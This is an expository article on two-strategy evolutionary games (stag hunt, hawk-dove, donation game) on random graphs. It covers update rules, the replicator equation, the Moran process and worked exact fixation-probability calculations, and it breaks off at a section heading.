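# Two-Strategy Evolutionary Games on Random Graphs: How to Work Out Which Strategy Persists

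## The game, the random graph and the ways a contest can end

An evolutionary game is a model of a population whose members meet, earn payoffs that depend on what both parties do, and change their behaviour in response to those payoffs. Biologists interpret the payoff as offspring and the change as inheritance. Economists and sociologists apply much the same mathematics to people who imitate or adjust to one another. In the simplest version, each player holds one of two strategies. The players may occupy the vertices of a graph and play only with their neighbours, the players joined to them by an edge. In a random graph, the edges are placed at random. The problem is to work out which strategy persists, or whether both do, given the payoffs, the rule by which players change strategy, the starting state and the probability that two players are connected.

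### Origins

Classical game theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944, concerned players who reason perfectly. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, describe evolutionary game theory as a move towards players of bounded rationality, who follow simple rules and whose behaviour therefore has a history. Much of this branch grew out of the puzzle of why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Male snakes, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price took up this puzzle in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for a win and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. A "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, lost 19.5 points on average against another Hawk, while a "Mouse", which retreats from any dangerous move, gained 19.5 against a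 Hawk. Mice could therefore invade a population of Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population uses it.

The five strategies did not include "Dove". The two-strategy contest, in which an animal either escalates or only displays, appears in Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976).

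In these models any animal could meet any other. Nowak and May dropped that assumption in the early 1990s by placing players on a square lattice, where they played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting scores higher than cooperating against any opponent. Durán and Mulet recount in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs* that each site passed to the highest scorer among its owner and the immediate neighbours, and that for some payoffs cooperators and defectors coexisted in complicated shifting patterns. They then moved the game to random graphs, which have no geometry and let the modeller set the number of neighbours directly. When all players had equally many neighbours, the final share of cooperators jumped at particular payoff values, which they could calculate. When the number varied from player to player, the number of jumps grew without limit and the share of cooperators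 never settled. In *Best Response Dynamics on Random Graphs*, Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2020) proved results covering every symmetric two-strategy game under one updating rule.

### The game

A symmetric two-strategy game has four possible payoffs. The payoff to a player who uses strategy A against an opponent who uses B is u(A,B). Symmetry means that neither player has a special role, so the same four payoffs apply to both. On a graph, a player uses one strategy against all neighbours at once and receives the sum of the payoffs.

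| Game | Strategy A | Strategy B | u(A,A) | u(A,B) | u(B,A) | u(B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | stag | hare | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Hawk-dove | hawk | dove | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Donation game | cooperate | defect | b − c | −c | b | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a prize worth 4, and an injury subtracts 6 from an animal's payoff. Two hawks fight, and each wins half the time and is injured half the time, so each gets an average payoff of (4 − 6)/2 = −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves share it. The donation game is the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b is larger than c, and a defector gives up nothing.

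Two differences in payoff classify any such game. The first, u(A,A) − u(B,A), is how much better A does than B against an A-player. The second, u(B,B) − u(A,B), is how much better B does than A against a B-player. If both are positive, a player does better by matching the opponent, and the game is a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, with differences of 2 and 1. If both are negative, a player does better by differing from the opponent, and the game is an anti-coordination game, such as hawk-dove, with −1 and −2. Otherwise, one strategy does at least as well as the other against every opponent, and the game is a dominance game, which Chellig and colleagues call degenerate. The donation game is a dominance game because defecting yields a payoff exactly c higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

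Coordination and anti-coordination games each have two pure Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. In the stag hunt, the equilibria are stag-stag and hare-hare. In hawk-dove, one player plays hawk and the other plays dove, and either player can be the hawk. The payoff skew λ is the ratio of the two differences, and it measures how far a game favours one equilibrium over the other.

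With more than one neighbour, the classification becomes a threshold on the share of neighbours playing a given strategy. Take a player with k neighbours, of whom s hunt stag. Hunting stag earns 4s and hunting hare earns 2s + (k − s), so stag earns more exactly when s exceeds k/3. If four of nine neighbours hunt stag, hunting stag earns 16 and hunting hare earns 13. If three do, both earn 12. In the hawk-dove game, the same calculation shows that a hawk earns more than a dove when fewer than two thirds of the neighbours are hawks.

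A threshold of one third makes this a mild stag hunt. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, Miękisz uses payoffs of 5 and 0 for stag and a constant 3 for hare, so stag is the better choice only when more than three fifths of opponents hunt stag. Hare is then risk-dominant, meaning it has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who chooses by tossing a fair coin, even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. With the payoffs in the table, by contrast, stag earns an average of 2 against such an opponent and hare earns 1.5. Stag is therefore both the better convention and the safer one, so if it fails to spread, the cause must be something other than risk.

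### The random graph

The usual random graph is G(n,p), which Edgar Gilbert introduced in 1959. It has n vertices, and each pair of them has an edge with probability p, independently of the other pairs. A player's degree, or number of neighbours, averages very nearly d = np. For large n and moderate d, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having exactly j neighbours is e^(−d) · d^j / j!. At d = 10, about 96 per cent of players have between 4 and 16 neighbours.

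The graph's connectivity matters most for the game. A component is a set of players who are linked to one another, and to nobody else, by chains of edges. When d is below 1, the largest component has on the order of log n players, where log is the natural logarithm. At d = 1, it has on the order of n^(2/3). Above 1, a single giant component contains a positive fraction S of the population. A player lies outside the giant component when none of the player's neighbours belongs to it. This has probability e^(−dS), so S satisfies S = 1 − e^(−dS).

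As the mean degree d grows, the giant component soon includes nearly every player, but a few remain isolated until d is surprisingly large. A given player has no neighbours with probability e^(−d), so the expected number of isolated players is n · e^(−d). This falls to one only when d reaches log n, which is 13.8 for a million players.

| Mean degree d | p for n = 1,000,000 | Expected isolated players | Largest component |
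|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000005 | 607,000 | a few dozen players |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 368,000 | of the order of 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.000002 | 135,000 | 797,000 |
| 5 | 0.000005 | 6,700 | 993,000 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 45 | all but about 45 |
| 13.8 | 0.0000138 | 1 | all but about 1 |
| 17 | 0.000017 | 0.04 | everyone, in about 96 draws out of 100 |

Gilbert's theorem gives the exact point of the transition. If d exceeds log n by an amount that grows without limit, however slowly, the graph is connected with high probability, meaning a probability that tends to 1 as n grows. If d falls short of log n by such an amount, at least one player is isolated with high probability. Chellig and colleagues note that when d is large but still below log n, every component other than the giant one is a tree of at most log n players, and many are single vertices.

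The threshold rises very slowly with population size, from 6.9 for a thousand players to 22.8 for eight billion, so a connected random graph can still be extremely sparse. Such a graph also has very few triangles, because two neighbours of the same player are joined only with probability p, which is 1 in 100,000 when d = 10 and the population is a million. In real social networks, two friends of the same person are far more likely to be friends with each other.

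### How a contest ends

Fixation means that every player holds the same strategy and nobody ever leaves it. Unanimity is a weaker condition: all players hold the same strategy at the same time, even if they later all switch together. The hawk-dove game illustrates the difference. Suppose that in every round all players switch at once to their best response, the strategy that would have given them the highest payoff against their neighbours' current strategies. In a population of hawks, everyone gets −1 per neighbour and would have got 0 as a dove, so everyone becomes a dove. Doves get 2 per neighbour and would have got 4 as hawks, so everyone becomes a hawk again. Chellig and colleagues prove that anti-coordination games on dense enough random graphs end in this two-round cycle, with unanimity but no fixation.

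Coexistence means that both strategies remain present, either forever or for a time that grows very fast with n. The definition includes the second case because a connected population always ends up uniform if players change strategy only by copying a neighbour and who copies whom is partly random. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* takes this fact as its starting point. From any mixed state, some sequence of copying events leads to uniformity, and a uniform population has no other strategy left to copy. This holds even in the hawk-dove game, where each strategy does better when it is rare. The payoffs affect how long uniformity takes, which can be too long to matter in practice. Under best response, which involves no randomness, even a connected graph can stay mixed forever.

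On a disconnected graph, a contest can end with both strategies present, whatever the game. An isolated player has nobody to copy and earns nothing under either strategy, so it keeps its starting strategy. Suppose a million players start the donation game at d = 10, each cooperating with probability one half, and update by best response. After one round, every player with a neighbour defects. About 45 players have no neighbours, and about half of them cooperate for ever. These 20-odd cooperators persist only because they are isolated, so they are not evidence that the game lets the two strategies coexist.

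Small components may never settle on one strategy. At d = 5, a graph on a million vertices contains about 113 pairs of players connected only to each other. If such a pair starts the stag hunt with one stag and one hare, and both players update at the same time by best response, each switches to the other's strategy, and they keep swapping indefinitely.

Researchers usually handle disconnected graphs by discarding them or by looking only at the giant component. *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* discards them because the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy introduced by a single player reaches fixation, is formally zero on a disconnected graph. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* does the same for random graphs of eight players. In populations that small, discarding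 disconnected graphs biases the sample towards graphs that are denser than p suggests. At p = 0.2, a random graph on eight vertices has 5.6 edges on average, but it needs at least seven to be connected.

### Where chance enters

In the models of Durán and Mulet and of Chellig and colleagues, the graph and the starting strategies are random, but every update after that is deterministic. In copying models, the updates are random too. A statement such as "stag takes over with probability 0.9" is therefore ambiguous unless we know what it averages over. It could mean that stag takes over in 90% of runs on a given graph, or that it is certain to take over on 90% of graphs.

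The modeller also chooses whether to keep the graph fixed, which suits lasting ties, or redraw it each round, which suits chance encounters. Redrawing removes the problem of isolated players, since a player without neighbours in one round will probably have some in the next.

Under simultaneous best response, redrawing G(n,p) also guarantees that stag hunt players eventually coordinate. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, any graph can occur in any round. If at least one player hunts stag, the next graph might be a star with that player at the centre, and everyone else would then choose stag. The graph after that might be complete, and all players would see enough stag hunters to choose stag. This sequence is very unlikely, but it can begin in any round while the population is mixed, so the population cannot stay mixed forever.

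The guarantee is only that the players will agree, and if just one of them starts out hunting stag, they will probably agree on hare. With d = 10, the stag hunter has about ten neighbours, and only those with at most two neighbours of their own would switch to stag. On average, about 0.005 of them do. The stag hunter switches to hare because all of its neighbours hunt hare.

Whether redrawing the graph helps or harms a strategy can depend on the order in which players update. Suppose an even number of players are on a ring, so that each has two neighbours, and one stag-hunting neighbour is enough to make stag the better choice. At the start, only one player hunts stag. If the ring is fixed and all players update at once, stag and hare spread into an alternating pattern in which every player switches strategy each round, forever. If the players are instead placed at random on the ring each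 round, stag is certain to take over, because the number of stag hunters never falls and the random placement keeps breaking up the alternating pattern.

If one randomly chosen player updates at a time on the fixed ring, the stag hunter and its two neighbours are each equally likely to be the first to change strategy. If a neighbour changes first, the two adjacent stag hunters support each other from then on, so stag wins with probability 2/3. Reshuffling the ring can separate the pair, which lowers the probability below 2/3.

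### The well-mixed benchmark

In a well-mixed population, everyone plays with everyone, so the graph is complete, which is G(n,p) with p = 1. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) treats this case as the reference point for any claim about the effects of structure. A single differential equation describes a very large well-mixed population.

Miękisz derives the equation by supposing that in a short time ε a fraction ε of the players take part in games, and that each of these leaves behind as many players of its own strategy as its payoff. Let x be the share of A-players, and let U_A and U_B be the average payoffs of the two strategies at that share. Dividing the new number of A-players by the new total and letting ε shrink to zero gives the replicator equation:

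dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U_A − U_B)

Negative payoffs such as the hawks' −1 would make no sense as numbers of offspring, but adding the same constant to all four entries repairs that and cancels in the difference. The share stops changing at 0, at 1 and, in coordination and anti-coordination games, at the mixed equilibrium where the two strategies earn the same:

x* = [u(B,B) − u(A,B)] / [u(B,B) − u(A,B) + u(A,A) − u(B,A)]

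For the stag hunt, U_A − U_B = 3x − 1, so x* is one third, and it is unstable. A population that starts with 30 per cent stag hunters ends up all hare hunters, and one that starts with 40 per cent ends up all stag hunters. For the hawk-dove game, the difference is 2 − 3x. Hawks increase when they make up less than two thirds of the population and decrease when they make up more, so the population settles at two thirds. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that, in general, the share of hawks settles at the prize divided by the cost of injury, here 4/6. Each player then earns 2/3 on average, although in a population of only doves each would earn 2. In the donation game, the difference is −c at every x, so cooperation dies out from any starting share below 1.

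The replicator equation has no luck in it. In a finite population luck can carry a worse strategy to fixation or wipe out a better one, and the standard yardstick is a mutant of constant fitness r among players of fitness 1. At each step one player, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, puts a copy of itself in the place of another player chosen at random. This is the Moran process, after Patrick Moran, who proposed it in 1958. Whatever the number of mutants, a loss of one is 1/r times as likely as a gain of one. Let φ(i) be the chance of fixation starting from i mutants. Each increment φ(i+1) − φ(i) is then 1/r times the one before, and the n increments must add up to 1. Summing the geometric series gives the chance for a single mutant:

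φ(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^n)

With n = 100, a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage succeeds about 9 times in 100, and one with a 1 per cent advantage succeeds 1.6 times in 100. A neutral mutant (r = 1, where the formula tends to 1/n) succeeds once in 100, and one with a 10 per cent disadvantage succeeds about three times in a million. As n grows, the formula tends to 1 − 1/r for r above 1 and to 0 for r below 1. The formula changes slightly if the player to be replaced is chosen first and the others then compete for the place, but *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* gives the same limits for both versions.

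In a game, r changes with each strategy's share of the population. A lone stag hunter in a large population earns nothing while the hare hunters earn about 1 per encounter, and stag hunters gain the advantage only once their share passes roughly a third. A lone hawk earns 4 to the doves' 2, but hawks lose their advantage when their share reaches about two thirds. The common ratio 1/r is therefore replaced by a different ratio for each number of mutants, and the geometric series becomes a sum of products.

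## The rule by which players change strategy

In a well-mixed Moran process, a player's copy can replace any member of the population, but on a graph it can replace only a neighbour. The modeller therefore has to choose an update rule, which sets whether births or deaths come first, what players know and whose payoffs they compare. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of models that go beyond the replicator equation, treats the update rule as a source of variation separate from the graph that researchers had tended to overlook.

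### One hawk, five rules

Take a hawk in the hawk-dove game with two hawks and two doves as neighbours. It earns −1 from each hawk and 4 from each dove, 6 in all. Most rules also use the neighbours' payoffs, which depend on the neighbours' own neighbours. Assume these:

| Player | Its neighbours | Summed payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk | 2 hawks, 2 doves | 6 | 1.5 |
| First hawk neighbour | 3 hawks, 1 dove | 1 | 0.25 |
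| Second hawk neighbour | 2 hawks, 2 doves | 6 | 1.5 |
| First dove neighbour | 3 hawks, 5 doves | 10 | 1.25 |
| Second dove neighbour | 2 hawks, 2 doves | 4 | 1 |

Under **best response**, the player adopts whichever strategy would earn more against its neighbours' current strategies, keeping its own if they tie. The hawk would earn only 4 as a dove, less than it earns now, so it stays a hawk. The rule suits people or firms who understand the game and can see their neighbours' strategies but do not look ahead. Under a noisy version, the logit rule, the player picks each strategy with probability proportional to exp(U/K), where U is the payoff that strategy would earn and K is the amount of noise. At K = 1, the hawk switches with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 12 per cent.

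Under **imitate the best**, the player compares its payoff with those of all its neighbours and copies the highest scorer. *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Epperlein, Siegmund and Stehlík, 2014) defines a version in which the player keeps its strategy if a hawk and a dove tie for the top score. The rule describes people who can see how well others are doing but do not know why. The hawk copies the first dove with certainty, and its payoff falls from 6 to 4 if its neighbours stay as they are. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) notes that imitators who copy a better-paid neighbour may earn less as a result.

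**Pairwise comparison** requires less information. The player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability given by the Fermi function:

1 / (1 + exp(−(neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/K))

At K = 1, the hawk copies the first dove with probability 0.98 if it picks that dove, and the second with probability 0.12 if it picks that one. It picks each a quarter of the time, so it changes strategy with probability (0.98 + 0.12)/4, or about 28 per cent. This rule is a suitable model of people who hear about one acquaintance at a time and sometimes misjudge who is better off.

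Under a related rule, proportional imitation, players never copy anyone who earns less than they do. In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) set the chance of copying as the payoff difference divided by the product of the larger of the two players' degrees and the widest gap between payoffs in the game. Here, a player who has picked the first dove copies it with probability 4/(8 × 5), or 10 per cent, and the chance of both picking and copying it is 2.5 per cent. Szabó and Fáth show that proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population.

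Under the **death-birth** rule, a player chosen at random dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each winning with probability proportional to its fitness. If fitness equals summed payoff, the doves have 14 of the neighbours' 21 points, so a dove replaces the hawk with probability 2/3. The rule fits organisms that die for reasons unrelated to the game and leave room for a neighbour's offspring. Nowak and colleagues also interpret it as social learning, where a person reconsiders their strategy and tends to copy successful neighbours. In the imitation rule of Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, in *Evolutionary graph theory*, the player's own strategy also competes, which lowers the hawk's chance of changing to 14/27, or 52 per cent.

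**Birth-death** reverses the order. In each step, a player is chosen from the whole population with probability proportional to fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. This describes a population in which reproduction drives turnover and offspring push out established neighbours. The first dove has eight neighbours and the second has four, so on average one in eight of the first dove's offspring replaces the hawk, and one in four of the second's. In a population of 100 players whose payoffs add up to 500, the chance per step that a dove replaces the hawk is (10/8 + 4/4)/500, or 0.45 per cent. Under death-birth it is 0.67 per cent, because the hawk must first be the one player in a hundred that dies.

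The next table gives the hawk's chance of becoming a dove when it updates or, under death-birth and birth-death, when a neighbour's offspring replaces it.

| Rule | Payoffs summed | Payoffs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0 |
| Imitate the best | 100% | 0 |
| Pairwise comparison, K = 1 | 28% | 20% |
| Death-birth, fitness = payoff | 67% | 56% |
| Birth-death, fitness = payoff | 56% | 48% |

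Modellers mostly choose between birth-death and death-birth arbitrarily, according to *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025). In their model, the population follows birth-death when the natural death rate is zero and approaches death-birth as the rate grows. This shift turns a star graph from a structure that helps advantageous mutants into one that hinders them. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each step death-birth with a fixed probability and birth-death otherwise. A modeller who cannot justify either pure rule can vary that probability to see whether the conclusion holds.

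### Why copying cannot revive a strategy

A hawk whose four neighbours are all hawks earns −4 but would earn 0 as a dove. Under the imitation, pairwise comparison, death-birth and birth-death rules, it still cannot become a dove, because it can only keep its own strategy or take a neighbour's. An all-hawk population therefore stays all hawk. Cimini points out that noise does not change this, because a player who imitates by mistake still copies another player.

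Under best response, the hawk becomes a dove at once. Szabó and Fáth call rules of this kind innovative. But best response revives a lost strategy only if switching to it would raise a player's payoff. In a population of hare hunters, a player with four neighbours gets a payoff of 4 and would get 0 by hunting stag, so stag hunting does not return. To bring back a strategy regardless of its payoff, the modeller must add mutation (occasional random switches) or let best responders make mistakes.

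A population can stop changing without being in equilibrium. If players make no mistakes, the states where best response stops changing the population are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game on the graph, but a copying rule also stops when everyone plays hawk, even though any player would gain by switching.

### Summed or averaged payoffs

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) adds up a player's payoffs over its neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) use the average. If all players have the same degree, the two conventions rank them in the same order. On G(n,p), degrees vary and the conventions can disagree. They do so for the hawk under imitate the best, where the first dove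 earns 10 because it plays eight games but earns less per game than the hawk. Summing makes sense if each game takes little time and brings a separate gain, while averaging makes sense if players divide a fixed amount of time among their neighbours. Summing gives well-connected players an advantage, which matters most on graphs with hubs.

Under imitate the best, summing also means that adding a constant to all four payoffs can change who switches. Subtracting 2 from each payoff in the hawk-dove game leaves the Nash equilibria the same, but the hawk now has −2 and the first dove −6, so the hawk no longer switches. With averages or equal degrees, the constant cancels when players compare scores, so it has no effect under imitate the best or pairwise comparison. It still has an effect under death-birth and birth-death, because a positive constant brings the ratios between players' fitnesses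 closer to 1. Adding 1 to the averaged payoffs in the example lowers the hawk's chance of changing under death-birth from 56 to 53 per cent. A constant has no effect under best response, because the player compares two strategies against the same neighbours.

### All at once or one at a time

In synchronous updating, all players choose their next strategy based on the same current state and then switch together. In asynchronous updating, one randomly chosen player updates at a time, and the next player responds to the result. Szabó and Fáth associate synchronous updating with distinct generations or seasonal breeding, and asynchronous updating with overlapping generations and most economic settings. A modeller can move between the two by letting each player update with probability μ in each round. At μ = 1 everyone updates together, and as μ approaches 0 simultaneous updates become rare.

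A fair comparison between updating all players together and updating them one at a time needs the same total number of updates in each case. The simulations in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) ran for 10,000 rounds when all n players updated together and for n × 10,000 steps when one player updated per step.

Players who use best response cannot cycle endlessly if they update one at a time. In the hawk-dove game, this follows from a quantity V, equal to minus the number of hawk-hawk edges minus twice the number of dove-dove edges. When one player switches, V changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. If the hawk in the example became a dove, its payoff would fall from 6 to 4, and V, counted on its own edges, would fall from −2 to −4. Since best responders switch only when they gain, V rises with every switch, and it cannot rise forever on a finite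 graph. If two players switch at the same time, each can cancel the other's gain, so V may not rise and the argument fails.

All these rules assume that players meet all their neighbours before anyone changes strategy. *Evolutionary game theory* examines a well-mixed population in which selection acts after a single game between two players. The outcome then depends only on what the two strategies earn against each other, and the one that earns more takes over from almost any starting state. In the hawk-dove game, a hawk earns 4 against a dove and the dove earns 0, so the doves die out instead of settling at one third of the population. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter earns 2 against a stag hunter's 0, so hare hunters take over even when a large majority starts out hunting stag.

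### Strong or weak selection

In death-birth and birth-death models, a parameter w sets how strongly payoffs affect fitness. A player with payoff P has fitness 1 − w + wP. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff, as in the calculations above, so payoffs cannot be negative. At w = 0, the game has no effect. Weak selection means that w is close to zero. At w = 0.01, the hawk's chance of becoming a dove under death-birth falls from 67 per cent to 50.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent it would have with no selection. In pairwise comparison, a large K makes selection weak.

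Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak defend weak selection by arguing that any one game contributes only a little to a player's success in life. Weak selection also makes the problem easier to solve mathematically. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that there is no efficient general method for determining which strategy succeeds on an arbitrary graph at arbitrary selection strength, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For weak selection, they give an exact method that works on any graph, and their simulations agree with it closely at fitness costs of up to 2.5 per cent.

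Weak selection can be a demanding condition in a large population. The fixation formulas of Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak require n to be far below 1/w, so with a million players, w must be far below one in a million. Ohtsuki et al. show that the donation game is exempt because a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains the same amount whether the opponent cooperates or defects. The stag hunt and hawk-dove games lack this property.

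### Playing with some, copying others

People do not always learn from those they deal with. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) therefore uses two graphs on the same players. The interaction graph determines who plays with whom, and the replacement graph determines who can copy or replace whom. Best response needs only the interaction graph. For the other rules, suppose the hawk plays with all four neighbours but cannot copy the first dove. Under imitate the best it now stays a hawk, and under death-birth its chance of changing drops from 14/21 to 4/11.

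Let each player have h playing partners and g role models, of whom l are both. Under death-birth and weak selection, natural selection favours cooperation in the donation game if

b/c > hg/l

If a player's four partners are also its four role models, the benefit must exceed four times the cost, which is the single-graph rule b/c > k. If the player still has four of each but only two neighbors fill both roles, the benefit must exceed eight times the cost. Copying places cooperators next to one another on the replacement graph, but they benefit from each other only if they also play together. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak derived the condition by an approximation and tested it with 15 million simulated runs for each setting. The critical value of c/b was about 0.018 lower than predicted with 100 players and 0.0035 lower with 500.

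Drawing the two graphs independently from G(n,p) would remove nearly all of this advantage, because a player would have on average only about d²/n neighbours that appear in both graphs, where d is the mean degree. For a million players with a mean degree of 10, that is 0.0001 neighbours per player.

### Matching the method to the model

| Rule | Updating and selection | Graph | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
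| Best response | All at once | Large G(n,p) | Follow the strategy shares among neighbours from round to round and bound the chance of exceptions |
| Best response or logit | One at a time | Any | Use V; under logit, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to exp(V/K) |
| Imitate the best | All at once | Any | List all 2^n states if n is small; otherwise simulate until a state recurs |
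| Pairwise comparison or proportional imitation | Either | Complete, very large | Differential equation for the share of each strategy |
| Pairwise comparison, death-birth or birth-death | One at a time, any strength | Complete, finite | Exact fixation probability as a sum of products |
| Death-birth or birth-death | One at a time, weak | Large, random, equal degrees | Pair approximation, which tracks the strategies of linked pairs |
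| Death-birth or birth-death | One at a time, weak | Any connected graph | Linear equations for the times at which random walks meet |
| Any copying rule with chance | Strong | Any other | Solve for all 2^n states if n is small; otherwise simulate |

The random-walk method also covers summed payoffs and separate interaction and replacement graphs. For best response, the choice of method is the same whether payoffs are summed or averaged, because dividing both options' payoffs by the same number of neighbours does not change which is higher.

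Simulations can mislead even when the rule is deterministic. On a finite graph, the population must eventually repeat a state and then cycle or stand still, but this can take a very long time. In *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2022) started a prisoner's dilemma with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators, with all players imitating the best at the same time. The population took 1,016,833,950 rounds to enter its final cycle, which was four rounds long. Cooperators then made up about 1 per cent of the players, whereas an earlier estimate, based on a very large symmetric pattern, had put their long-run share at about 32 per cent.

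## Computing fixation probabilities exactly and by simulation

On a complete graph, only the number of mutants matters, which is why the fixation probability reduces to a sum of products. On other graphs it also matters where the mutants are. A state is therefore a full list of which players are mutants and which are residents, the original type, and n players have 2^n such lists. The standard exact method, first-step analysis, treats the fixation probability φ(s) from each state s as an unknown and links the unknowns by considering what can happen in one step:

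φ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · φ(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that the population can be in after one step, including s itself. The value of φ is 0 when there are no mutants and 1 when there are only mutants. Solving the linear equations gives the other 2^n − 2 values.

### Three players in a line

In this example, three players form a line, mutants have fitness 2 and residents have fitness 1. Each state lists the players from left to right, with 1 for a mutant and 0 for a resident. The eight states are 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 011, 101 and 111. Since the line looks the same from either end, φ(001) = φ(100) and φ(011) = φ(110).

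Under birth-death, the three fitnesses in state 100 are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. The left player reproduces with probability 2/4 and can only replace the middle player, which leads to 110. The middle player reproduces with probability 1/4 and replaces the left player half the time, so the mutant disappears with probability 1/8. Every other event leaves the state as it was. The same reasoning gives the remaining equations:

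φ(100) = 1/2 · φ(110) + 1/8 · φ(000) + 3/8 · φ(100)

φ(010) = 1/2 · φ(110) + 1/2 · φ(000)

φ(110) = 1/5 · φ(111) + 1/5 · φ(100) + 3/5 · φ(110)

φ(101) = 4/5 · φ(111) + 1/5 · φ(100)

State 101 cannot arise from a single mutant, so we can ignore the last equation. With φ(000) = 0 and φ(111) = 1, the first equation becomes φ(100) = 4/5 · φ(110) and the third becomes φ(110) = 1/2 + 1/2 · φ(100). Together they give φ(100) = 2/3 and φ(110) = 5/6, and the second equation then gives φ(010) = 5/12. The fixation probability averaged over the three starting vertices is (2/3 + 5/12 + 2/3)/3 = 7/12, or 0.583. The Moran formula for a complete graph of three players gives 4/7, or 0.571.

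Under death-birth, each player dies with probability 1/3. If the middle player dies in state 100, a mutant with fitness 2 competes with a resident with fitness 1, and the mutant wins with probability 2/3. If an end player dies, the middle player fills the place unopposed. The equations are:

φ(100) = 2/9 · φ(110) + 1/3 · φ(000) + 4/9 · φ(100)

φ(010) = 2/3 · φ(110) + 1/3 · φ(000)

φ(110) = 1/3 · φ(111) + 1/9 · φ(100) + 5/9 · φ(110)

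φ(101) = 1/3 · φ(111) + 2/3 · φ(100)

The solution is φ(100) = 1/3, φ(110) = 5/6 and φ(010) = 5/9, with an average of 11/27, or 0.407. For the complete graph, *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* gives the death-birth formula

φ = [(n − 1)/n] · (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^(n−1))

which is 4/9, or 0.444, for three players. The line therefore helps this mutant slightly under birth-death and hinders it under death-birth. The best starting place also changes. Under birth-death the middle is a bad place to start because both neighbours send all their offspring there. Under death-birth it is a good one because only the middle player can fill a vacancy at either end.

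The same equations give the expected length of a contest if we add 1 to the right-hand side for the step just taken and set the value to 0 in both uniform states. Under birth-death, a contest on the line lasts 5.25 steps on average.

### From constant fitness to a game

For a general graph, Hindersin, Möller and colleagues (2015), in *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs*, write out the transition probabilities under both rules. Let F be the total fitness of the population. Under birth-death, a resident at vertex v becomes a mutant with probability

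(r/F) · Σ 1/deg(u)

where the sum runs over v's mutant neighbours u and deg(u) is the degree of u. Under death-birth, if m of the resident's k neighbours are mutants, the probability is

(1/n) · rm / (rm + k − m)

In a game, a fitness f(u) that depends on the current strategies of u's neighbours replaces the constant r. In the birth-death formula, f(u) moves inside the sum and F becomes the population's total current fitness. In the death-birth formula, rm becomes the total fitness of the mutant neighbours, and k − m that of the resident neighbours. The factors 1/deg(u) and 1/n stay the same, as do the two known values and the number of equations.

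Suppose a single hawk appears among doves on the line, with summed payoffs and selection strength w = 1/3. Fitness is then proportional to 2 plus the payoff:

| State (1 = hawk) | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The birth-death equations become

φ(100) = 6/14 · φ(110) + 6/14 · φ(100)

φ(010) = 10/14 · φ(110)

φ(110) = 5/16 + 1/4 · φ(100) + 7/16 · φ(110)

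and their solution averages 0.615. The next table adds the death-birth result, a single stag hunter among hare hunters and the complete graph. A mutant with no advantage would score 0.333 throughout.

| Mutant | Birth-death, line | Birth-death, complete | Death-birth, line | Death-birth, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fitness 2 | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.407 | 0.444 |
| Hawk | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.333 | 0.476 |
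| Stag hunter | 0.209 | 0.167 | 0.321 | 0.222 |

With constant fitness, the update rule determines whether the line helps the mutant. In these two games, the line hinders the hawk and helps the stag hunter under both rules. Part of the difference comes from summing payoffs, because an end player on the line plays one game while everyone on the complete graph plays two.

### How far exact solution reaches

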